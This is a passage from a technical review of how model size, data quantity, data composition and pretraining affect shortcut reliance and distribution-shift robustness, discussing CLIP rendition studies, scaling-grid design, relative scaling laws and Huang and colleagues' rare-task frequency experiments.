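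The two 10× rows have a gap of 15 points at equal total quantity, but they also differ in the number of images per test class. Only about a tenth of the ImageNet-1k images belong to the 100 classes in the test, so the JANuS network was trained on roughly ten times as many images of those classes. To isolate composition, a researcher has to match the number of images per class as well as the total.

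Two choices in the procedure also affect the curve. Feuer and colleagues trained every JANuS model for 256 passes, so twenty times the data also meant twenty times the compute. They reported each model's checkpoint with the highest average robustness, so they used the shifted test sets to decide when to stop. To separate quantity from composition, they could have trained the same network on random 5%, 10% and 50% samples of the full mixture.

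The two studies conflict less about the role of data than their conclusions suggest. Fang and colleagues used a measure that removes the effect of accuracy, and found that the source of the images mattered but their quantity did not. Quantity appears to matter a great deal in the JANuS results, but the measure used there includes the effect of accuracy, and the sources changed along with the quantity.

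The main disagreement is over architecture. With the training data held to ImageNet-1k, VOLO, a recent transformer, scored .707 on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because ResNets misclassify them, while VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, scored .195. Their published scores average .68 and .37 over all four shifts. Feuer and colleagues argue that such recent models no longer follow the trend that the earlier argument against other factors relied on. But newer architectures don't always do better. On the smallest JANuS set, a standard small vision transformer with 88% as many parameters as the ResNet-50 scored .256, against the ResNet's .424, and with 20× the data it still trailed, .576 to .702.

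In the controlled runs, larger ResNets were usually more robust, but the benefit was limited when data were scarce, and extra size could reduce robustness with 120,000 images or fewer. The trend was steeper in a survey of some 650 released models, where 63% of those with over 100 million parameters were among the 100 most robust, compared with 3% of those with fewer than 50 million. But many of the large models were also trained on more data, so the controlled runs are better evidence about the effect of size.

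### Taking the drawings out of LAION

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested in 2023 whether CLIP does well on drawings only because its training set contains near-copies of the test images. They removed the 8.3 million images, about 4% of the training set, that resembled an ImageNet-Sketch drawing more closely than any ImageNet training image did. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary test images would be expected to score about 14%, so near-copies explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

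Removing images that resemble a test set can leave many images of the same kind in the training data. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They applied the classifiers to a version of LAION that the earlier study had pruned against six test sets together, and found at least 11 million renditions still in it. A model trained on that data could have learned what drawings look like from drawings of other things.

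They then built LAION-Natural, about 57 million images that the classifier identified with high confidence as photographs, and trained about 28 CLIP models of one size on different subsets and mixtures. The table compares four training sets of 57 million images each. The researchers had removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets.

| Training set | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
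|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a point. This comparison is cleaner than the one with the random sample, which also contains many images that fit neither category. But the researchers did not match the objects shown in the two training sets, so adding renditions may also have changed which objects appeared most often.

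On most rendition tests, models trained only on photographs were about 40% as accurate as models trained on equally large random samples of LAION, and this ratio stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million images. More photographs did help when renditions were added to the training data, because a model that had seen more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The value of one kind of data therefore depended on the amount of the other, which a single coefficient for "data" would not capture.

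Mayilvahanan and colleagues connect this result to image models' known shortcut of relying on texture rather than shape. The link is plausible because their labelling rule counts an image as a rendition when its textures are flat or simplified. They suggest that more photographs alone will not remove the shortcut. The experiment is only indirect evidence for that. A line drawing of a cat removes the texture cue without making it point to another animal, so it is not a strict counterexample, and lower accuracy on renditions could also come from unfamiliarity. A picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant would test the shortcut directly.

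### Pretraining data and named shortcuts

Fewer studies hold the network fixed, change the pretraining data and measure a particular shortcut. The CounterAnimal results come close to this design. With the B/16 backbone, replacing LAION-2B with the similarly sized DFN-2B reduced the accuracy drop by 5.6 points, more than the average gain from moving to the larger L/14 backbone.

Whether a network has any pretraining at all can matter too, as it did for the ResNet-18 trained on dogs and cats. But pretraining leaves a good deal of shortcut reliance in place. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports how the same pretrained architecture classified each group in Waterbirds and CelebA, averaged over five runs:

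| Group | Correct where the shortcut helps | Correct where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (on water, on land) | 92.7% | 47.2% |
| Landbirds (on land, on water) | 99.4% | 76.0% |
| Blond people (women, men) | 82.7% | 40.4% |

The network was pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, but it still misclassified more than half of the waterbirds on land. On the Waterbirds test set, its answers matched the true labels about 82% of the time and matched a shortcut rule, "waterbird only if the bird is a waterbird and the background is water", about 83% of the time. These figures show how much reliance on the shortcut remains after pretraining. Measuring how much pretraining removed would require matching runs from random weights on the same two datasets.

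New pretraining data can also introduce shortcuts. *ModelDiff* (2022), a method for comparing the features that networks learn to use under two training procedures, showed that pretraining removes some shortcuts and adds others. If pretraining reduced a model's reliance on backgrounds, a diagnostic set for backgrounds would detect that change but miss the new shortcuts. Researchers who swap pretraining data should look for cues that only the new model uses, for example by searching its errors for shared features, and then build a test for each cue. If they already know which shortcut they want to study, they can set the number of counterexamples in the pretraining data directly rather than rely on a more varied source to supply them.

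## Training a grid of model sizes and data budgets

A size sweep measures the effect of model size at one token budget, and a data sweep measures the effect of data at one model size. A grid combines the two sweeps, with one model trained for every pairing of size and token budget. The table gives invented values of shortcut reliance, in percentage points, for four sizes and three budgets.

| Model size | 10 billion tokens | 30 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
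|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 300 million | 42 | 41 | 40 |
| 1 billion | 42 | 40 | 38 |
| 3 billion | 42 | 39 | 36 |

The largest model trained on the most data relies on the shortcut six points less than the models in the top row and left-hand column, which all show a reliance of 42 points. A researcher who trained only the models in that row and column would miss this difference and might conclude that neither size nor data matters. Measuring the interaction requires at least two sizes at each of two data budgets, because an interaction is a difference between the effects of size at different budgets.

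The reliance values follow R = a + b·n + c·d + g·n·d, with a = 40, b = −2, c = −4 and g = −4. In this equation, n is the number of tenfold steps in model size from 1 billion parameters, d is the number of tenfold steps in training data from 30 billion tokens, and a threefold step counts as half a step. Making the model ten times as large changes reliance by b + g·d, which is 0 points at 10 billion tokens, −2 at 30 billion and −4 at 100 billion.

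The grid pairs every model size with every data budget, so log N and log D are uncorrelated, and a regression can separate their effects without the loss of precision that occurs in a near-compute-optimal family. The grid doesn't need a separate axis for compute, because model size and token count determine it.

### Choosing the cells

If model sizes and data budgets rise by the same factor, the diagonals of the grid also compare models at matched compute and at a roughly constant ratio of tokens to parameters. The 300-million-parameter model with 100 billion tokens, the 1-billion model with 30 billion and the 3-billion model with 10 billion all take 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations to train. Their reliance is 40, 40 and 42, so the largest model looks worst at matched compute. On the other diagonal, the 300-million model with 10 billion tokens, the 1-billion model with 30 billion and the 3-billion model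 with 100 billion all have 30 to 33 tokens per parameter, and reliance falls from 42 to 40 to 36 as size increases.

Two sizes and two budgets are enough to estimate an interaction, but a U-shaped trend shows up only with three or more levels.

The simplest data axis uses nested random samples of one corpus, so that the 30-billion-token sample contains the 10-billion-token one, and trains for a single pass over each. Unique data and tokens seen then rise together while the mixture stays the same. A study of repetition or diversity needs a different axis. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) varied quantity and diversity separately in image models. More data of the same kind was not enough for the models to recognise unseen combinations of familiar concepts. A wider range of combinations helped even at a fixed dataset size, an effect that a grid varying only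 quantity would not have shown.

### What the grid costs

The four sizes add up to 4.4 billion parameters and the three budgets to 140 billion tokens, so training all twelve models takes

6 × (4.4 × 10⁹) × (140 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.7 × 10²¹ operations.

Nearly half of that, 1.8 × 10²¹, goes on the single largest model with the largest budget.

To use less compute, one can train each size once, on 100 billion tokens, and save checkpoints at 10 and 30 billion. This takes about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations, but the cells then differ in how much of the learning-rate schedule they have completed. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and a model tends to improve quickly as they do. The 10-billion-token checkpoint has not had that improvement, so the measured effect of data includes the effect of finishing the schedule.

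According to *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), all Pythia sizes followed a cosine learning-rate schedule over the same 143,000 steps, so every checkpoint before the last comes from an unfinished schedule. The paper also reports that all sizes were trained on the data in the same order, but it excludes the 2.8-billion-parameter model because its checkpoints might not match the published order. Anyone counting the counterexamples a checkpoint was trained on should check for the same mismatch.

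A compromise is to hold the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it only at the end. The researcher does one long training run per model size and, for each data budget, branches off a copy that finishes with a falling rate. If the final phase takes a fifth of the tokens, the branches for budgets of 10, 30 and 100 billion tokens start at 8, 24 and 80 billion.

| Design | Tokens processed per size | Operations | Schedule |
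|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve separate runs | 140 billion | 3.7 × 10²¹ | Finished in every cell |
| Checkpoints of four long runs | 100 billion | 2.6 × 10²¹ | Finished only at 100 billion tokens |
| Four long runs with branches | 108 billion | 2.9 × 10²¹ | Finished in every cell |

Branching uses only 8% more compute than reusing checkpoints. But in both of these lower-compute designs, the three cells for each size share their starting weights and much of their training. If one run starts unusually well, all three cells may benefit, so they aren't three independent observations.

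### Fitting the results and repeating the runs

The researcher fits the equation for R to the individual runs, then adds squared terms in n and d to check for curvature. The researcher also fits the model in log-odds, because an interaction can disappear or change sign when the scale changes.

Interactions are harder to estimate than average effects. Suppose runs that differ only in random seed vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is within the range Tu and colleagues found for fine-tuning on HANS. With one separate run in each of the twelve cells, the standard error is about 1.0 for the average effect of size, 1.4 for data and 2.5 for the interaction. The true interaction of −4 would then be only 1.6 standard errors from zero. Three runs per cell would reduce the interaction's standard error to about 1.5, but triple the training compute to 1.1 × 10²² FLOPs.

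Another option is to drop the 3-billion-parameter models and run the other nine cells three times each. This takes 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, slightly less than one run of the full grid, and gives standard errors of about 0.9, 0.9 and 2.3. Repeating the runs also makes it possible to measure the variation between them, which can't be distinguished from a badly fitting equation when each cell is run only once. But this option provides no data on models above 1 billion parameters.

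To get an interval for each coefficient, the researcher can repeatedly resample whole runs within each cell, refit the equation and see how much the coefficient varies. Resampling only test questions would ignore variation between runs, and resampling checkpoints would count the same run several times. For existing models, *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) notes that Pythia models have nine extra runs with different random seeds.

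If each run either learns the intended rule or doesn't, the result for a cell is a success rate, which takes many runs to estimate precisely. Chou and Hoang used 30 runs per configuration in their main experiments and 10 in some secondary ones. The 95% interval for the success rate is about 59% to 88% when 23 of 30 runs succeed, and about 49% to 94% when 8 of 10 do.

Outside shortcut research, the interaction between model size and training data is sometimes large enough to reverse the effect of size. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese* (2026) tested how well models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters predicted the time people spend reading Chinese words. On one set of reading times, larger models did best early in training, but the largest fell behind after about 1.2 billion tokens. On another set, larger models stayed ahead.

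In *Listen and Chant Before You Read*, Nomura (2026) trained tiny language models on piano music before text. Using the larger of two music datasets made the result 3% worse with 33,000 parameters, 3% better with 130,000 and 6% better with 400,000. The experiment used one seed per cell, so the switch from worse to better may be partly chance.

### 255 models at matched compute

Held and colleagues trained the largest set of models considered here, 85 on each of three text collections. CommonPile contains openly licensed text, DCLM Baseline is filtered web text, and Nemotron-CC mixes web text with synthetic rewordings. For each of several compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, they trained models of different sizes, giving the larger ones fewer tokens.

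This layout is a grid organized by compute budget. Within one budget, larger models train on fewer tokens, so the effects of size and tokens can't be separated, but a regression across several budgets can estimate b, c and g. Held and colleagues instead picked the best size at each budget to study how the gap between two kinds of test data changed as compute grew.

Their relative scaling law starts from the assumption that error E falls as a power of scale F, which can be compute, tokens or parameters:

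E(F) = α·F^(−β)

Dividing the error on the data of interest (the "treatment") by the error on a reference set (the "baseline") gives

G(F) = γ·F^Δβ, where γ = α_treatment/α_baseline and Δβ = β_baseline − β_treatment

The constant γ describes the initial gap, and Δβ describes how that gap changes with compute. A negative Δβ means the treatment improves faster and the gap narrows. If error on Nigerian English is 10% above error on US English and Δβ is −0.01, a hundredfold increase in compute cuts the excess to about 5%. Held and colleagues interpret a slope only if its sign is significant in a bootstrap test.

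The law describes the ratio of two losses, which can change even when the difference between them doesn't. Suppose loss falls from 2.0 to 1.5 on the baseline and from 2.1 to 1.6 on the treatment. The difference stays at 0.1, but the ratio rises from 1.05 to 1.07, so the treatment seems to fall behind. This can easily happen if one kind of text is inherently less predictable, because the law has no term like L₀ for loss that no model can remove.

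The dialect experiments used the written part of the International Corpus of English, which samples each national variety in the same way. In compute-optimal models, each tenfold increase in compute narrowed the gap with US English by 0.3% to 0.5% for Canadian English, but widened it by 0.5% to 0.9% for Sri Lankan English and 0.3% to 0.8% for Nigerian English. Across ten varieties, the gap tended to change more favourably with compute for those with more English speakers online (correlation of 0.82 to 0.84).

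Held and colleagues varied model size and the number of training tokens in separate sweeps. The gaps shifted when model size grew at a fixed number of tokens, but hardly changed when tokens grew at a fixed model size. The researchers conclude that model size drives the shifts.

The conclusion is plausible for the models tested, but the two sweeps cover only one row and one column of the grid. The token sweep used a model with only 40 million parameters. In the invented grid above, extra data don't help the smallest model but help the largest a great deal, and a token sweep on a small model can't rule out that pattern.

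The training recipe adds a second difficulty. Held and colleagues increased the batch size with the token budget to keep most runs near 65,000 steps. Where this would have pushed the learning rate too high, they used smaller batches and more steps, and they say these runs are probably not well tuned. They expect this problem mostly in small models with large token budgets, so a token sweep at 40 million parameters would run into it at the larger budgets.

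The paper also gives conflicting figures for the fixed data budget in the size sweep, 10 billion tokens in the text and about 500 million in the figure caption. A 1-billion-parameter model would have 10 tokens per parameter at the larger budget and half a token at the smaller, so the size effect could apply to quite different conditions. If the sweep came from the main set of models, 10 billion is more likely, because the compute range would then cover models from about 17 million to 1.7 billion parameters. At 500 million tokens, the smallest model would already have about 330 million parameters.

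### Testing those models on shortcuts

Dialect gaps are not shortcuts, since a model may predict Nigerian English badly because it has seen little of it, without following a misleading cue. But Held and colleagues released all 255 models, so anyone can test them for shortcuts without paying to train them.

The models in the grid have had no instruction training, so the easiest test compares the probabilities they give to two sentences, one favoured by the shortcut and one by the intended rule. Multiple-choice questions need more care because the scoring method can change the result. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, scale explained 28% of the variation in loss when Held and colleagues scored the letter of the answer, but 61% when they scored the letter and the full answer together. To test reliance on word overlap, a researcher could fine-tune every model on the same MNLI sentence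 pairs and test it on HANS.

The analysis should use all 85 models for each text collection, not only the best one at each budget, and fit b, c and g separately for each collection. If the three sets of coefficients agree, the result probably doesn't depend on one corpus. The analysis should leave out models that score at chance even on examples where the shortcut helps. The suite appears to have one run per combination, so it doesn't directly measure variation between seeds.

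A relative scaling law could use shortcut-inconsistent examples as the treatment and consistent ones as the baseline. Applying it to loss would be safer than applying it to error rates. RoBERTa-large's accuracy on consistent HANS pairs fell from 99.8% after one pass of fine-tuning to 99.6% after six, which doubles the baseline error. That would halve the ratio of inconsistent to consistent error even if accuracy on the inconsistent pairs stayed the same.

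### Robustness in search models

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted separate curves for model size and training data in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*. In dense retrieval, a search method, a network turns queries and passages into vectors and ranks the passages by how well their vectors match the query's. The English models were versions of BERT with 0.5 to 87 million non-embedding parameters, trained on data from MS MARCO, a set of web searches. The Chinese models were from the ERNIE family and trained on a similar set called T2Ranking.

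In the size sweep, every model trained on the full dataset. In the data sweep, the largest model trained on five random samples of 30,000 to 480,000 pairs of queries and relevant passages. Liu and colleagues measured loss on ordinary test queries and on shifted ones from other subjects and tasks, then fitted

L(N) = (M/N)^μ + δ and L(U) = (K/U)^η + δ′

where U is the number of training pairs and M, K, δ and δ′ are fitted constants. A larger exponent means that the reducible part of the loss falls faster.

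| Training set | Test queries | Size exponent μ | Data exponent η |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | Shifted | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| MS MARCO | Ordinary | 0.55 | 1.11 |
| T2Ranking | Shifted | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| T2Ranking | Ordinary | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The exponents don't support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that robustness depends more on data and ordinary performance more on size. The size exponents are nearly the same for both kinds of query, and on MS MARCO the data exponent is higher for ordinary queries.

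The absolute changes in loss give some support to the claim about data. On the fitted MS MARCO curves, going from 30,000 to 480,000 pairs lowers loss by 0.18 on shifted queries and 0.09 on ordinary ones, because the shifted loss starts higher. Increasing size from 0.5 to 87 million parameters lowers both by about 0.22, so these curves don't support the claim about size. In the Chinese models, however, a tenfold increase in size from 10 million parameters lowers loss more on ordinary queries (0.71) than on shifted ones (0.44).

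Every model trained for 10,000 steps, so the models with the fewest pairs saw each pair 16 times as often as the models with the most. The data exponents therefore combine the benefit of new pairs with the effect of less repetition.

The paper also gives a joint formula,

L(N, U) = [(M/N)^(μ/η) + K/U]^η + δ

For standard training in English, the fitted size exponent is 0.10 for robustness and 0.38 for ordinary performance, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' conclusion. But robustness here is an average that includes deliberately altered documents, and they found the results on those too noisy to fit without special training. The two sweeps also overlap only at the largest model trained on the full dataset, so any estimate of how a small model would do with few pairs depends on the assumed formula, not on a measurement. Their forecast that a 10% improvement on both counts would need a 175-billion-parameter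 model is even less reliable, because that is about 2,000 times the size of the largest model they fitted.

### Grids that come close to measuring shortcuts

No 2025 or 2026 study discussed here crosses several model sizes with several data budgets while also finishing and repeating every run and scoring both halves of a shortcut test. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues came closest in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025), which tested ten sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 points in training. The shortcut was to treat a word as likely because it is related to the rest of the sentence, a guess that is usually correct.

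In the hardest comparison, the shortcut conflicted with common sense. A model had to give a higher probability to a guest discovering the cure for a disease than to a medication discovering it. A guest discovering a cure is unlikely but possible, whereas a medication can't discover anything, even though the word is closely related to the topic. No model scored above chance at any point in training. Size made little difference and, if anything, the larger models got worse as training went on.

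In easier comparisons, such as a patient against a stamp, accuracy generally rose with training and the largest models finished highest. The difference between the two kinds of comparison grew, which suggests that larger, longer-trained models relied more on relatedness. However, each comparison has only 154 sentence pairs, so a score near 50% is uncertain by about 8 points either way, and all but the last checkpoint come from unfinished training schedules. Michaelov and colleagues plotted the curves but did not estimate the effects of size, tokens and their interaction. Someone could do this with their published data, and could add the runs with other seeds. The original tests, including those on 35 other models, took under two hours of GPU time.

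Two other studies vary the right factors but measure something other than shortcut reliance. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that three simple cues (word frequency, short word sequences and similarity to the context) explained up to 98% of the variation in models' word probabilities. Those cues are often right in ordinary text, so following them is not necessarily a fault. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) compared pretrained GPT-2 models on arithmetic problems and found an improvement from 124 million parameters to the next size up, but none beyond that. It measured loss on ordinary test problems, which can't show whether the larger models relied less on the shortcut.

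Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained a grid of models, varying two aspects of the data but keeping model size fixed at 11.5 million parameters. They used two corpora and three amounts of unique text from each, with three seeds per combination, for 18 runs in total. The intended rule was to use "she" after a girl's name, as in "Sue cried because she". The shortcut was to choose "he", the more common pronoun overall.

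On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the models kept the rule until the end of training in all nine runs. On web text they kept it in none, although one run had 77% accuracy, just below the 80% threshold. In the web runs with the most text, the models learned the rule early and later lost it. The amount of text affected how far accuracy fell but not whether the models kept the rule.

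Li and Sreedhar compared five Pythia models of different sizes, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. All five learned the rule early in training. The smaller models then lost it, with the smallest declining the most, while those with at least 410 million parameters retained it. This suggests that larger models can retain a rule that smaller ones lose, at least when trained on Pythia's text.

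Li and Sreedhar attribute the difference between the two corpora to examples of the rule being far more common in TinyStories. But children's stories differ from web pages in many other ways, and Li and Sreedhar acknowledge that this part of the experiment can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the rule's frequency. Doing so requires varying the rule's frequency within a single corpus.

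## Controlling how often counterexamples appear in pretraining

Researchers can vary a rule's frequency within a single corpus by inventing a task that ordinary text doesn't contain, writing examples of it, and inserting them at a known rate. They then train models of several sizes on the result. The rest of the text stays almost the same, so a difference between two runs of the same model size comes from the rate or from chance. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues ran an experiment like this for *Why Larger Models Learn More*, borrowing the method from research on memorisation.

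### Two invented tasks in ordinary text

They pretrained language models with the OLMo architecture on Dolma, a public text collection, at five sizes labeled 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B. The full parameter counts are higher, from 7.0 million to 4.7 billion. All but the smallest model have 16 layers, so the models differ mainly in width.

Both tasks use 100 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary, each with a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens appear in a row, followed by one of two possible answer tokens, which shows whether the first value is smaller than the second. In the example "address analyze pony", "pony" is the answer. In the modular addition task, the third token is the one whose value equals the sum of the first two, modulo 100. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. Half are for training and half for testing, so test accuracy shows whether a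 model has worked out the hidden values or only memorised pairs.

The frequencies ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. In the comparison runs, each batch held 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens, so one example per batch is a frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. The table lists how many examples some of the frequencies produce over roughly 50,000 batches.

| Frequency | Examples per batch | Examples in the whole run | Passes over the 5,000 training pairs |
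|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 5 million | 1,000 |
| 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 500,000 | 100 |
| 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 50,000 | 10 |
| 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in every 10 batches | 5,000 | 1 |

The last column shows that frequency and repetition rise together, because the number of distinct pairs is fixed. (The paper also describes the top of its range as about 1,000 examples per batch. That would be 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ on this count, so the highest figure must come from a different way of counting.)

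Larger models learned rare tasks that smaller ones did not. On modular addition, only the larger models went from memorising the training pairs to solving new ones, and only when the task appeared more frequently in the training data.

The advantage of larger models depended on the frequency. Huang and colleagues compared each model's loss on the comparison task with its loss on ordinary web text. At frequencies from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, models with the same loss on web text had about the same loss on the task, whatever their size. At 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, larger models had a lower task loss than smaller models with the same web-text loss, and the smaller models levelled off one after another. Matching models on web-text loss would therefore have hidden the whole effect of size at the higher frequencies, but not at the lowest.

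At that same low frequency, larger models also did better for a given amount of compute, even though they had seen fewer examples. The fixed-data and compute-matched comparisons therefore both favor larger models here, though the compute-matched comparison relies on measurements taken before the learning-rate schedules had finished.

The small models may have failed the comparison task because their learning rate was too low. All five sizes used the same rate, 3 × 10⁻⁴. Too little data is an unlikely reason, because with 210 billion training tokens, the 20M model had about 7,300 tokens per parameter, while the 4B model had about 45.

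### The same frequency in larger, rarer doses

In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues kept the average frequency of the comparison task constant and changed only the spacing of its examples. They inserted 1 example in every batch, or 10 every 10 batches, and so on up to 100 every 100 batches. Short gaps made almost no difference, but longer ones raised the task loss. A study that reports only the average frequency of its counterexamples therefore leaves out their spacing, which can affect the result.

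Their explanation is that ordinary text partly undoes what the model has learned from the last dose. They illustrate it with a network that has a single unit and two tasks, one common and one rare. The unit points in some direction between the two tasks, at an angle θ from the common one. Each training step on the common task pulls it back, and when θ is small, G such steps leave

θ_G ≈ θ₀·e^(−2ηG)

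where θ₀ is the angle just after training on the rare task and η is the step size. With η = 0.01, a gap of 10 steps preserves 82% of the progress on the rare task, and a gap of 100 preserves 14%. With a second unit, each task can have its own, and the common task no longer erases the rare one.

Larger simulated networks behaved the same way. When the gap grew from 64 to 1,280 steps, networks of every width retained less of the rare task, but the narrow ones lost far more.

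To look for this interference in the language models, the researchers selected the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients on the comparison task. They worked out which direction of change in those neurons would most reduce the task loss, then measured its cosine similarity to the updates from ordinary text. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.10 in the 20M model, with a spread of 0.09, and almost exactly zero in the 1B model, with a spread of 0.02.

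This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Taken literally, a positive average means that ordinary text pushed the small model towards solving the task, so any harm must come from the large swings between batches. Huang and colleagues attribute the 20M model's similarity to random collisions. Chance overlap shrinks as networks get wider, because two unrelated directions in a space of d dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√d. The 1B model is 2,048 units wide and the 20M model is 192 units wide, which would reduce the overlap by a factor of about 3.3 if the researchers compared equal numbers of neurons. The observed spread fell by a factor of about 4.5. Much of the difference might therefore appear for any task, whether or not either model had learned it.

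### Which features fit in a network of a given width

The paper's theory gives a rule for what a network of limited width will learn. In the simplified setting, each task k makes up a share π_k of the data and depends on a series of features. Feature j of the task has a strength λ_kj, which is how much of the task's error it removes. The utility of a feature is

u_kj = π_k·λ_kj

or task frequency times feature strength. Huang and colleagues proved that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility, whichever tasks they belong to.

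Suppose feature j has strength 1/j² in each of two tasks. The table ranks the features when the rare task makes up 5% of the data and when it makes up 15%.

| Rank | Rare task at 5% | Utility | Rare task at 15% | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common, feature 1 | 0.950 | Common, feature 1 | 0.850 |
| 2 | Common, feature 2 | 0.238 | Common, feature 2 | 0.213 |
| 3 | Common, feature 3 | 0.106 | Rare, feature 1 | 0.150 |
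| 4 | Common, feature 4 | 0.059 | Common, feature 3 | 0.094 |
| 5 | Rare, feature 1 | 0.050 | Common, feature 4 | 0.053 |
| 6 | Common, feature 5 | 0.038 | Rare, feature 2 | 0.038 |

When the rare task's frequency is 5%, a network needs a width of 5 to learn anything about it, but at 15% a width of 3 is enough. Raising the task's frequency can therefore substitute for increasing the network's size. A researcher could get a network of width 3 to learn the rare task's first feature either by widening it to 5 or by tripling the task's frequency from 5% to 15%.

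Training longer on the same mixture does not help. At width 4 and a frequency of 5%, swapping the weakest common feature for the rare one would raise the loss by 0.059 − 0.050 = 0.009, so training reverses that swap. In the simulations, tasks that did not fit after 100,000 steps still did not fit after 1 million.

With these strengths, the width needed for the first rare feature grows roughly as 1/√π. A task with a frequency of 1% needs a width of about 10, and one with a frequency of 0.01% needs about 100. How much the required width grows as a task becomes rarer depends on how quickly the strengths fall. If they fell as 1/j, the width would grow roughly as 1/π.

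Complexity also matters, because a complex task spreads its value over many weak features. When Huang and colleagues varied complexity across tasks, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but utility still did.

The proof applies to linear networks in which each task has separate directions and each input comes with a label identifying its task. The language models follow the general pattern, but nobody has measured utilities in them, so the rule can't yet predict how large a model has to be for a given frequency.

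### What more data could teach a smaller model

If a small model has a higher loss than a large one, it may need more data, or it may be too small to match the large one with any amount of data. Huang and colleagues separate the two cases by asking what loss the small model would reach with unlimited data. They call the difference learnable via data scaling if that loss is below the loss of the large model as trained, and learnable via model scaling if it is above.

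The loss formula with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted gives a worked example. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the size term is 0.357 and the data term 0.356, so the predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.713 = 2.530. Unlimited data would remove a smaller model's data term. To match the larger one, it therefore needs a size term of at most 0.713:

482.01/N^0.3478 = 0.713, which gives N ≈ 137 million.

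The next table shows how much data smaller models would need to reach the same loss.

| Model size | Tokens needed | Tokens per parameter | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 500 million | 48 billion | 96 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| 300 million | 150 billion | 500 | 2.7 × 10²⁰ |
| 200 million | 920 billion | 4,600 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| 150 million | 41 trillion | 270,000 | 3.7 × 10²² |
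| 100 million | No amount is enough | | |

A 150-million-parameter model could match the larger one in principle, but it would take about 300 times as much compute, which is impractical.

The same arithmetic splits a gap in loss into a part due to data and a part due to size. A 100-million-parameter model trained on 2 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 3.439, which is 0.91 above the 1-billion-parameter model's. Training the smaller model on unlimited data would reduce the gap by 0.83, leaving 0.08 attributed to size. But this split depends on how long the larger model trained. If both models had unlimited data, the gap would be 0.44, all of it due to size.

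The constants need checking because Huang and colleagues give different exponents for this formula, about 0.46 for size and 0.51 for data. In the paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, these numbers are instead the rates at which the best model size and the best number of tokens grow with compute, and they come from two different estimation methods. Using them in the formula instead of 0.3478 and 0.3658 would raise the threshold from 137 million parameters to about 535 million.

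The mistake also affects a step in the argument. Huang and colleagues say that the loss with unlimited data falls faster with size than the loss in compute-optimal training. With the refitted constants, the reducible part of the loss falls at nearly the same rate in both. Their conclusion still holds, because it requires only that some loss due to limited size remains however much data there is. The threshold for larger models does change. It stays at about a seventh of the larger model's size, or about 11 billion parameters for the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla.

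Even with the right exponents, 137 million is a rough figure. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally obtained give 83 million. The formula also assumes that size and data don't interact. With the coefficients that Videau and colleagues published for their own set of models, the formula gives a threshold of about 120 million, and their version with an interaction gives about 270 million. On another set, the figures are about 16 million and 57 million, though all four are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded. In both cases, allowing for the interaction at least doubles the size that a smaller model needs.

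Unlimited data is also far outside the range of the fits. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted runs grows.

Calling a task "learnable only via model scaling" always assumes a fixed data mixture. A small model might still learn the task if the training data included it three times as often.

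### Sharp thresholds in size and frequency

Long training runs give more direct evidence that small models cannot learn some things. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mix of invented biographies and educational web text. The models used the Pythia architecture and had between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer.

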